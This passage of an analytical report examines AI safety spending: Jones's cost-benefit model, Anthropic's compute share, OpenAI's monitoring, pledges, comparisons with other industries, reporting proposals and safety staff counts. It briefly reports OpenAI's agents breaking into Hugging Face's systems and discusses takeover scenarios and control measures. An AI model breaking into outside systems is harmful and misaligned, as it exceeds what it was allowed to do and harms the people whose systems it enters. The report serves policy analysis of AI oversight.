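| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, where the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. When he let the risk range up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

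Later versions keep the model but are a little more cautious. In his January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP was "likely optimal", but by March he had changed this to "could be optimal". The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, places the danger in "the next decade or two", where the working paper had "the next decade". In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion, straightforward to justify. In January 2026 he told Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where he teaches, that the figure should be at least 1 percent, or more than $310 billion a year.

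### Why the optimum should be below the willingness to pay

Suppose a programme costing $30,000 per person would halve a 1 percent risk of death. The reduction is worth $50,000, so people should buy it. A second programme at the same price would halve the remaining risk, but that reduction is worth only $25,000, so they should stop after the first. They would pay up to $100,000 to remove the whole risk, but the best amount to spend is $30,000.

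A result from computer security puts a limit on this gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2002 proof by Gordon and Loeb that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection is never more than about 37 percent of the expected loss. The same limit applies to Jones's curve. For a 1 percent risk and a $10 million life, the limit is about $37,000 per person, or roughly 2 percent of output a year for 20 years. The 6 percent from the simple calculation is therefore too high as a recommendation, even if money could eventually remove all the risk.

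Jones's baseline optimum is far above this limit. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $136,000 per person and, in the model, lower the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. People would pay more to remove a third of the risk than the $100,000 they would be willing to pay to remove all of it, and each life saved would cost about $41 million.

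This seems to be because the model counts ten years of spending when it calculates the effect on risk, but only one year of lost consumption when it calculates the cost. The baseline assumptions lead to the same conclusion without any algebra. Spending a year's GDP costs $86,000 per person and cuts the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000. Two economists discussed the paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Chevalier (2025) in *Existential AI risk* and Lashkari in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, but neither mentions the mismatch.

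Counting the cost of all ten years has the same effect on optimal spending as dividing the risk by ten. Jones notes that optimal spending in his model is zero at a risk of 0.1 percent, so the corrected answer for a risk of 1 percent is also zero. The optimum falls to zero in every other row of the table too, except the one that counts a future generation, where it falls to about 5 percent of GDP. If the other baseline assumptions stay the same, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent, and at a risk of 5 percent the optimum is about 8 percent of GDP a year. Large spending can therefore still be justified under other assumptions, but not under the selfish baseline that Jones presents as enough.

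### The Covid comparison

Jones compares AI risk to the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by limiting their activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so he suggests that comparable spending could be worthwhile.

At today's output, the 4 percent of GDP given up in the pandemic is $3,440 per person. If giving it up had removed the whole 0.3 percent risk of death, each life saved would have cost about $1.1 million, roughly a ninth of the VSL that Jones uses. At $1.1 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk from AI is worth about 0.7 percent of output a year for 20 years, compared with nearly 6 percent at $10 million a life. The pandemic is therefore a precedent for spending some money on AI risk, but a poor precedent for spending as much as the amounts in Jones's table.

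The $1.1 million per life is a rough figure because it depends on how many more Americans would have died without the precautions. Covid killed 1.3 million even with them. *The Benefits of Coronavirus Suppression*, a cost-benefit analysis of the first wave, finds that stay-at-home orders and other restrictions appear to have slowed the virus, but this finding rests only on a comparison with projections. If the precautions prevented half as many deaths as the calculation assumes, each life saved cost $2.3 million.

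The victims were also mostly old. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, allowed for this by multiplying the added risk of death by the years of life victims would lose and by the value of each year. If the average victim had 15 years left instead of 40, the $10 million benchmark would fall to about $3.75 million, still more than three times $1.1 million.

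Hall and colleagues calculated that people should have been willing to give up 28 percent of a year's consumption to avoid a Covid mortality rate of 0.44 percent. People actually gave up about 4 percent. Either the country did much too little about Covid, or people will not pay as much for safety in a national emergency as the value of a statistical life implies. Jones accepts that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

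Chevalier found a similar gap in spending on asteroids, which resemble AI more closely because a large one could kill everyone. She estimated that the US had spent at most $3 billion on planetary defence and had cut the ten-year risk to its population by about 1.2 in 100,000, which implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life. Her estimate relies on a guess that the programme halved the risk. In a 2023 survey, only 9 percent of Americans thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, so the low spending may reflect how poorly people judge small probabilities rather than a low value placed on survival.

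### Are the probabilities good enough?

The estimates of AI risk are opinions. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Lashkari warns that the answers may reflect the survey's framing, and quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complained that many of the questions took the perspective of people already worried about extinction. In *I think we will be ok*, Gans argues that a superintelligent AI would have reason to kill people only if they threatened it, and that people are unlikely to threaten something so valuable to them. His argument doesn't cover an AI that harms people for some other reason, such as competition for resources.

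Jones's defence is that he assumed only 1 percent, well below the survey, and tested values down to zero. This is not a good answer, because with all ten years of cost included, the model justifies no spending at 1 percent. At the surveyed researchers' figure, it justifies spending about 8 percent of GDP.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a separate model and reaches a conclusion like Jones's. It finds that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in safety, and that if nobody can reduce the risk to zero, society might do better not to build the technology at all. The agreement between the two models gives some support to the general conclusion, but Growiec and Prettner take their probabilities from the same uncertain debate as Jones.

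### Does the value of a life scale up?

Jones applies VSL to a risk about a thousand times larger than the risks economists derive it from. A person's income limits what they can pay, so willingness to pay per percentage point of risk should fall as the risk grows. Hall and colleagues found this in their Covid model, where nearly doubling the mortality rate, from 0.44 to 0.81 percent, raised willingness to pay only from 28 to 41 percent of a year's consumption.

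Jones partly allows for this, because in his model each dollar of consumption matters more as people give up more of it. A little evidence also suggests that a 1 percent risk is not too large for the method. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019), a work on computer-aided diagnosis, describes one expert's answers when asked what he would pay to avoid risks of death between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20. They stayed within a factor of two of a constant value per life. However, these are one person's answers to hypothetical questions, and at a 10 percent risk the simple calculation would require $1 million from each American.

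### Is extinction more than the sum of the deaths?

Both discussants question whether the loss of humanity equals the sum of the losses of each person. It does for a selfish person. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) shows formally that such a person plans the same way for their own death as for everyone's, since either ends their life.

People who care about others have reason to pay more. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that expected deaths are a poor measure for a risk-averse community, because it may consider a small chance of losing everyone worse than a certain loss with the same expected number of deaths.

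Extinction would also prevent future people from existing. Jones adds a term for them, and counting just one generation the size of today's population nearly doubles the optimal spending in his baseline. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, advise against relying on this argument in public policy. They argue that counting the whole future would require the present generation to accept extreme sacrifices to protect it, and that democratic governments cannot adopt such a policy. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophes. For AI, that depends on whether the risk is high enough or safety is cheap enough, because Jones's selfish baseline doesn't support much more spending once the full cost is included.

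### Would the money buy safety?

Jones assumed the effect of spending on risk without data from which to estimate it. In his model, more spending never increases the risk. One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, feared that a sudden $100 billion a year could increase it, since many people in the field already believe that others in it are doing so. Another commenter pointed out that some charities save a life for about $5,000. This matters to a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible, but Jones asks how much people should spend on their own safety.

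Gans objects that the only known way to reduce the risk is to slow AI down dramatically. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect AI development, so it is hard to treat spending on safety separately. A slowdown would delay any benefits of AI. Jones's slides summarise an earlier model in which cautious people accept at most a 2 percent risk of extinction in return for faster economic growth, but around 25 percent if AI also halves death rates. A delay could therefore lead to additional deaths as well as financial losses, and the spending model leaves this out.

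On the other hand, the first dollars may do much more good than Jones's curve implies, because he set its slope by imagining an entire year's GDP being spent on the problem. At $10 million a life, spending $100 billion is justified if it saves an expected 10,000 Americans, which requires cutting the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points. On the baseline curve, it would cut the risk by only about 0.001 points, but nobody knows the true figure, and a few successful research projects could plausibly achieve three times as much.

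### From a national target to a company's share

This break-even figure is probably the most useful result. A government considering a $100 billion programme can ask whether a cut of 0.003 percentage points is believable, without first agreeing on the total risk. Jones's percentages are harder to use because they depend on several guesses at once.

Both figures describe what a society should spend, so they don't measure how hard a company is trying. Chevalier notes that Jones doesn't specify who would pay. A government could fund all of it while developers did nothing. Countries can also leave the cost to others, since everyone benefits if one of them prevents extinction. Chevalier gives the example of asteroid defence, where the US and Europe do nearly all the spending.

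Dividing an industry-wide spending target among companies requires another rule. Suppose the target is $100 billion and one developer has 40 percent of the industry's revenue but 20 percent of its computing chips. That developer would owe $40 billion if the government divided the target by revenue and $20 billion if it divided the target by chips. Jones raises the possibility of taxing the chips and using the money for safety research, which would amount to dividing by chips. Charging each company for the risk it creates would make more economic sense, but it would require estimates of that risk, which developers don't have.

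The cost of meeting a company's assigned share depends on what the company gives up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that can take computing power for safety either from its customers or from research on more capable models. Taking it from customers leaves the development schedule unchanged. Taking it from research delays new models, which gives safety work more time but makes customers wait for better services. In Gan's baseline case, taking it from customers costs less if they can use the computing power freed when the research ends, and taking it from research costs less if they can't. Two developers could therefore devote the same amount of computing power to safety at quite different costs to themselves and their customers.

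## The share of money and computing power spent on safety

To divide a safety target among AI developers, a government would first need to know what they already spend, but developers publish very little about this. In September 2026, Anthropic released one of the few figures, an estimate of the share of its research compute that went to safety. The estimate covers only one week, and it measures computing power, while nuclear operators, aircraft makers and drug companies record their spending in money.

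### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety. According to Infobae, the work that counted as safety included alignment (trying to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and evaluations (testing what a model can do and how it behaves). The total excludes the compute used to answer customers' questions, so it would normally also exclude a filter that checks those questions for dangerous requests.

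Anthropic counts work that serves safety and capability equally as capability work, which could lower its safety share considerably. Suppose that out of every 100 units of research compute, 6 serve safety alone, 20 serve both purposes equally and 74 serve capability. The safety share is 6 percent under Anthropic's rule, 16 percent if the shared work is split evenly, and 26 percent if all of it counts as safety. The 20 units are invented, and without the real number outsiders can't tell how much the rule lowers the share.

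A strict rule makes it harder to look good by relabelling. Westover and Sheffield (2026) arrive at a similar rule in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, but their aim is to slow AI development by limiting the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. Because they expect companies to reframe their work to escape the limit, they would rather count a harmless project as capability work than miss one that speeds up AI. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, partly because they want companies to be free to use the remaining compute for safety.

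They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for a speed limit but less suitable for measuring safety effort, because much safety research needs little compute.

Anthropic published another figure, 12 percent, and news reports differ on what it measures. Soni describes it as the share of compute for AI-run research that went to safety, as do Infobae, Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* and The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives 12 percent as the share of all research compute that AI-driven work used, which would not measure safety spending. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the spending as safety monitoring and gives a range of 6 to 12 percent depending on the type of research,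 which fits Soni's account.

Soni's version is probably right, because several newsrooms reported it in September, when Anthropic published the figures, while the EconoTimes article appeared more than a month later. If so, AI-driven research used at most about half of the research compute that week, since safety's 12 percent share of that half would equal its 6 percent share of the whole. If AI-driven research used a quarter, safety took 4 percent of the rest. AI agents would then be doing proportionately more safety work than people, perhaps because safety teams adopted them early.

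Figures from a single week can be misleading because the share spent on safety drops whenever a large training run starts. Anthropic expects its figures to change if companies agree to slow down together, and it plans to have outside evaluators monitor the figures from inside the company.

### From compute to dollars

The Indian Express reports that the draft of Anthropic's share prospectus did not disclose the company's spending on safety research, and that Anthropic described the returns on its safety investments as unclear. Anthropic filed the public version on 26 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the company's three main costs as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research is presumably part of research and development, along with the training of new models.

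The filing does allow a rough estimate. The table applies the 6 percent safety share from July 2026 to Tom's Hardware's estimates of what Anthropic spent on compute for training, research and internal use. Nobody has published a safety share for 2025, so the 6 percent used for that year is an assumption.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
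| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Safety compute, at 6% of the line above | $72 million | $356 million |
| Safety compute as a share of all compute | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Safety compute as a share of revenue | 6.2% | 2.2% |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's spending on safety compute rose fivefold in a year but fell by almost two-thirds as a share of revenue, because revenue grew fourteenfold.

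The dollar figures leave out salaries, which probably make up a larger share of the cost of safety research than of training large models. The figures may also be too high in one respect, because the "internal use" of Claude includes work unrelated to research.

The accounts also have no line for the cost of delay. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Such a delay could easily cost a fast-growing company more than several months of safety research, but it would appear only as late or lost revenue. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, which a company selling shares has an obvious reason to do.

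### Monitoring and restrictions at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

A 20 percent monitoring overhead is less than a 20 percent share of compute. If a job needs 100 units of compute and monitoring adds 20, monitoring takes 20 of the 120 units, or about 17 percent. Monitoring would take an even smaller share of OpenAI's total compute if the company monitored only some of its work. The 20 percent figure also covers a different activity from Anthropic's 6 percent, which is for safety research. A company could monitor its models thoroughly and do no safety research, or the reverse.

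A restriction can also leave the total use of compute almost unchanged, as it did at OpenAI. On 7 August, OpenAI moved Astra, its most advanced model, into more secure computing environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the following week the allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop.

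These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the analysis, and that total use fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI therefore gave up time on its best model but very little compute. A measure of total compute would not have shown the restriction, nor would a measure of the safety share if the chips went to capability work on other models.

### Pledges and targets

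In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, called Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. According to Gan, OpenAI pledged the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years.

OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured "to date" in July 2023, so the amount was fixed and would not grow as the company secured more. Suppose it had 100 units by then and secured another 900 over the next four years. It could keep the promise in full with 20 units, which is 2 percent of the 1,000.

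The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. *Fortune* reported later that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI had published no schedule for delivering the compute and had no outside auditor, so the public learned of the shortfall from people who had left or who spoke anonymously.

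In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Unlike OpenAI's pledge, the proposal applies to the current budget, so the amount would grow as the budget grew, and it covers all spending, including salaries. "Ethical use" also includes work on harms such as discrimination, which Anthropic might not have counted in its 6 percent.

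If the proposal were applied to compute alone, a third of Anthropic's $5.93 billion would be nearly $2 billion in six months, compared with the $356 million in the table. Taking the difference from other research would cut the compute for that research by about 29 percent.

Bengio and colleagues based their one-third target on a judgement that safety should receive money on a scale comparable to capability, not on an estimate of risk. The target is easy to understand and audit, but it would stay the same whether AI turned out to be fairly harmless or extremely dangerous.

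### Shares in nuclear power, aviation and drugs

Safety can account for a few percent of a nuclear plant's costs or most of them, depending on what an accountant includes. The American Action Forum's estimate of ongoing regulatory costs is at the low end. It equals a few percent of the annual cost of running an American plant, which is typically several hundred million dollars.

Safety accounts for a higher share of construction costs. The cost of US containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, so the increase that Eash-Gates and colleagues studied makes up more than half of the 2017 cost. Safety inspection and quality control account for about 30 percent of the increase, and therefore at least 15 percent of the 2017 cost. Including research that was partly about safety raises the share to at least 30 percent. These figures cover only the safety work added since 1976. If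 the building were classified by its legal purpose, its entire cost would count as safety spending.

Aircraft makers' published accounts usually give a total for research and development without listing certification separately. Even a separate figure would be hard to interpret as safety spending. Test flights that show the FAA how an aircraft behaves when an engine fails also help the manufacturer improve the design, and the manufacturer needs the certificate to sell the aircraft.

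A better method would use the DO-178C standard, which sorts onboard aircraft software into five levels according to how bad a failure would be. Software must meet 71 objectives if its failure could cause a crash, but only 26 if its failure would be a minor nuisance. If a company estimated the cost of developing the same program at both levels, the difference would be a fair estimate of what it spends to make that program safer. That estimate would still cover only software, and it would include some testing that a careful company would do anyway to avoid expensive faults.

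The economists DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen published a well-known estimate of drug development costs in the *Journal of Health Economics* in 2016. Using data from ten companies, they put the average out-of-pocket cost of developing one approved drug at about $1.4 billion in 2013 dollars, including the cost of drugs that failed. About $965 million of this went to trials in people, and the rest to earlier work in laboratories and animals. Their figures imply that Phase I trials, which mainly test whether people can tolerate a drug and at what dose, cost about $214 million per approved drug. Like Anthropic's measurement, the estimate relies on company data that outsiders can't inspect.

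| What counts as safety | Share | Share of what |
|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic's safety research | 6% | Research compute in one week |
| Inspection and quality control added since 1976 | At least 15% | Cost of a US containment building |
| The same, plus partly safety-related research | At least 30% | Cost of a US containment building |
| Phase I drug trials | 15% | Development cost per approved drug |
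| All drug trials | 69% | Development cost per approved drug |

If every trial counts wholly as safety, drug companies have by far the largest share, more than ten times Anthropic's. But under Anthropic's rule for shared work, a drug company would have to leave out its later trials, which are the most expensive, because they also test whether the drug works. Its share would then fall to about 15 percent, close to the lower figure for the containment building.

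A strict accountant could also count Phase I trials as joint work, because they identify the dose that the company will eventually sell and so serve production as well as safety. That would leave only some animal testing and a few extra safety studies counted as safety spending, and the drug company could drop below Anthropic into last place even though it had run exactly the same trials.

The last column of the table presents an equally serious problem. Shares of research compute, of one building's cost and of a drug's development budget are calculated from different totals, and none is a share of a company's total spending. The table shows how much a definition can change a figure, but it can't be used to rank the industries.

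### Gan's model of the right share

Measured shares can't show whether a developer spends enough on safety. Judging that requires a model of what the compute would achieve. Gan's model deals with the choice between taking safety compute from customers and taking it from capability research. It starts with 50 percent of compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

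The model covers a period in which AI advances from automating programmers' work to outperforming top experts at everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. The risk is that people permanently lose control of AI. Each month spent at a given level of capability adds to this risk, and so does each step up to a higher level. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk.

A regulator wants the lowest possible chance of catastrophe, subject to two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent (about two months' worth) of the services they would have received during the 18 months. No advance in capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake.

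The cost of taking compute from research depends on how much this slows it. Gan assumes that the pace of research varies with the square root of its compute:

pace relative to full speed = √(research share ÷ original research share)

Halving the research share therefore reduces the pace to 71 percent of its previous level. On this assumption, moving Anthropic to the one-third target would slow its other research by about 16 percent, even though that research would lose 29 percent of its compute.

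In Gan's main numerical result, taking extra safety compute from customers and spending it mostly in the early months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the starting chance is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. In the rules Gan tested, letting the regulator slow research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point.

Early spending works better for two reasons. Knowledge gained in the first month protects people for the rest of the period. Compute is also less valuable to customers at the start, when there is less of it and the AI models are weaker, so they lose less by giving it up. This model has no single right share. A developer that spends 10 percent on safety now and 4 percent later may do better than one that spends 7 percent throughout, although a one-week snapshot taken late in the period would make it look worse.

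A regulator might still prefer a constant share because it is simple to enforce. Gan finds that choosing the share before anyone knows how well safety research works is only slightly worse than choosing it afterwards. The exception is when safety work also advances capability, because safety compute then speeds up the danger it is meant to reduce.

These results depend heavily on the inputs. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and Gan presents it as a judgement, not an estimate. The model also assumes that a company reliably reduces risk when it puts compute into safety research, but nobody has measured by how much.

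One of Gan's conclusions relies on real accounts but is less secure than it looks. In the model, capability research becomes the cheaper source of safety compute once it takes more than 64 percent of total compute, even if customers could use all the compute that the research eventually frees. Gan notes that in one developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which matches the figures in Anthropic's filing.

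However, the 73 percent includes free access to Claude, safety research and internal use. Subtracting Tom's Hardware's estimate for free access leaves 66 percent, and subtracting 6 percent of that for safety leaves 62 percent, which is below the threshold. If free access cost nothing, the figure would be 69 percent. Subtracting other internal uses would lower both figures, so the accounts don't show which source is cheaper.

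### A market model with smaller accidents

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) asks how much companies will spend on safety if they care only about profit. His model covers everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, but not catastrophes.

One company provides an AI model, and at least two competing firms pay to use it. The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee, decides how much further training to do with its own data, and chooses how much to sell. The firms pay for any accidents, through lost reputation or fines. Tsoy writes a firm's cost per unit of output as:

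c = a + b ÷ n^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, n is the effective amount of safety data, and β describes how easily the model learns. If β is one-half, a firm needs four times as much data to halve the avoidable part of its costs. A firm's own data counts for more than the provider's because it is closer to the task. The provider's data, however, helps every firm.

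Competition generally pushes the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. The agency gains those customers, but the industry as a whole does not.

The provider may invest too little in safety. Suppose that $10 million of safety training would save five firms $3 million each. The total savings of $15 million exceed the cost, so the training is worth paying for. But if bargaining lets the provider collect only half of the savings through higher fees, it receives $7.5 million and loses $2.5 million. Tsoy finds that making the provider liable for accidents leads to similar results.

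In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety raises investment, whether it applies to the provider or to the firms. An earlier model by Laufer and colleagues suggested that weak rules could reduce safety, but Tsoy doesn't find this when he includes competition and bargaining. Very strict rules reduce profits and could slow AI adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy doesn't recommend a percentage for companies to spend on safety, but his model suggests that measuring developers alone could be misleading, because their customers may do much of the safety training. If a bank spends heavily to make a chatbot safe, none of that money appears in the developer's accounts. Two developers that spend the same share on safety could be part of supply chains that spend very different amounts on it.

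Tsoy's model probably applies poorly to the worst dangers. A travel agency loses money when its chatbot embarrasses it, but no firm could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and most of the victims would be neither its customers nor its investors. A profit-seeking company therefore has much less reason to prevent such harm than to prevent the accidents in the model.

### Proposals for standard reporting

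Without common rules, each developer can choose what to publish and when. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public information on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Information on safety spending largely depends on similar releases.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that companies could report regularly. Most of the researchers work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The paper is mainly about how far AI is taking over AI research, but several of the measures would also help people compare safety investment.

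Chan and colleagues' measures include the distribution of compute among different uses and the capital share of research spending, which is the share spent on things such as chips instead of people. A rising capital share would suggest that AI is replacing researchers. This shift would also affect comparisons of safety investment, because a company that moved its safety work from staff to AI agents would report more safety compute and fewer safety researchers for the same work. Chan and colleagues stress that no single measure is enough and that their measures are most useful together.

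They also recommend that companies track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research, starting with tests of the models and surveys of staff. They suspect that safety research may be harder to speed up because its progress is harder to measure. If AI makes capability research three times as productive and safety research only twice as productive, a company that holds safety's share of compute at 6 percent will still see safety research fall behind.

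Because companies may not want rivals to know how they use their compute, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the compute and capital figures confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would show whether safety was keeping up overall, but they would hide the differences between companies. If one developer spends 2 percent of its compute on safety and another of the same size spends 10 percent, the published figure is 6 percent.

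In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company publish its own figures and have an independent auditor check them. In their invented example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 19 percent for serving customers, 4 percent for other research, including safety, and 4 percent for filters that detect misuse. Reporting research and filters separately would solve one problem with Anthropic's measurement, which covers only research compute.

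They then want companies to move compute from capability research to other uses. They roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI rapidly improves itself. They think even this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

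On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a reporting system in which a company would log every job that runs on its chips, along with the hours used, the type of chip, the user, the model and the data. It would then sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen think this basic version is too easy to cheat once a company's speed of development depends on the result. They argue that extra checks could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditor.

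That would be accurate enough to confirm a cut in capability research from 64 percent of compute to 20 percent, but it may not be accurate enough for safety research. If the 6 percent error is a share of all compute, it is larger than Anthropic's estimated safety share, and an auditor could not rule out that a company reporting the same share was doing no safety research.

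## The share of staff who work on safety

Outsiders can't see how an AI developer uses its chips, but many of its employees describe their jobs on LinkedIn. Staff numbers are therefore one of the few inputs outsiders can estimate without the company's help, and they measure skilled labour, which compute figures leave out. However, it is hard to decide who counts as safety staff. In older industries, most people who prevent accidents have job titles that don't mention safety.

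### The Glass.ai count

For her Bloomberg column of 18 March 2026, Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for staffing figures. When they declined, she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people whose work included aligning AI with human values, keeping systems secure or protecting users' mental health. It identified 373 people working full time on safety, about 3.4 percent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

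The full column, which Mint republished, gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, which had 119 of the 373, leaving 254 across the other three companies. Anthropic's headcount in March has to be estimated. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that the company had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, after growing by about 170 percent in a year. That implies roughly 2,000 employees in September 2025 and probably a little over 3,000 by March, so the 119 would be between 3 and 4 percent of staff, close to the average for all four companies.

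OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and DeepMind said people across the company contributed. xAI did not reply. Anthropic said that safety was "not siloed into one function" and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. Anthropic was objecting both that Glass.ai missed some full-time safety staff and that other employees do safety work as part of their jobs. It could settle the first objection from its own personnel records.

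The count could also be too high, because Glass.ai included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting security flaws. Bug bounty participants are usually outsiders, so including them raises the number of safety staff without raising the number of employees.

### How far the share could move

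The table shows the effect of two possible errors. Glass.ai may have found only half of the safety staff, and perhaps only half of all employees belong in the denominator, since salespeople and accountants don't build AI models.

| Assumption | Safety staff | Staff in the denominator | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As counted | 373 | 11,000 | 3.4% |
| Glass.ai missed half the safety staff | 746 | 11,000 | 6.8% |
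| Only half of employees belong in the denominator | 373 | 5,500 | 6.8% |
| Both | 746 | 5,500 | 13.6% |

Halving the denominator is about right for Anthropic, where technical departments employ 56 percent of staff, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. It is probably wrong for DeepMind. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) point out in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that Google's existing sales organisation distributes DeepMind's models, so DeepMind's workforce of about 4,000 should include few salespeople. xAI hires its own people to label training data, which its rivals tend to outsource, and these extra staff make its safety share look smaller.

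Nobody has shown that Glass.ai missed half the safety staff, and the true error could be larger. But for a third of the 11,000 to be working on safety, Glass.ai would have to have missed nine out of ten of the safety staff, or four out of five with the smaller denominator. Olson is therefore probably right that full-time safety staff are a small minority, although 13.6 percent is too large to call a "rounding error".

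Part-time safety work is harder to account for. Suppose a company with 2,000 employees has 100 full-time safety staff and 1,000 engineers who each spend a tenth of their week on safety. Counting only the full-time safety staff gives 5 percent. Adding up hours gives the equivalent of 200 full-time people, or 10 percent, and counting everyone who does any safety work gives 55 percent. The company could truthfully say that safety is part of most employees' jobs, even though it takes up a tenth of their combined working time.

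The same problem affects counts of the wider field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates how many people work on AI safety across many organisations. In a discussion of the analysis, its author explained that often only some of the staff at non-technical organisations focus on AI safety. The author guessed the fraction for each organisation and accepted that some guesses might be too high.

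### Publications and job advertisements

If job titles are unreliable, a company's research output might indicate the balance of its work. One analyst collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index, all published between 2016 and 2025, and used Google's Gemini model to classify each by title alone as safety, capabilities or other. The safety share fell clearly over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI and DeepMind. The companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did, so the results don't support a firm ranking.

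Anthropic's decline may not be real, because the analyst's search seems to have missed the company's separate alignment blog. One reader listed more than a dozen safety posts that appeared only there. Anthropic may also have published many posts on its main site about products such as Claude Code, its programming tool. DeepMind's share is low partly because it publishes a lot of work in other sciences.

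Secrecy is a more serious problem for this method, because companies rarely publish research that would help a rival improve its best models. Suppose a developer finishes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, then publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the capability projects. Safety makes up 40 percent of its publications but only 10 percent of its projects. If the company published less of its capability research, the safety share of its publications would rise even though the research itself had not changed.

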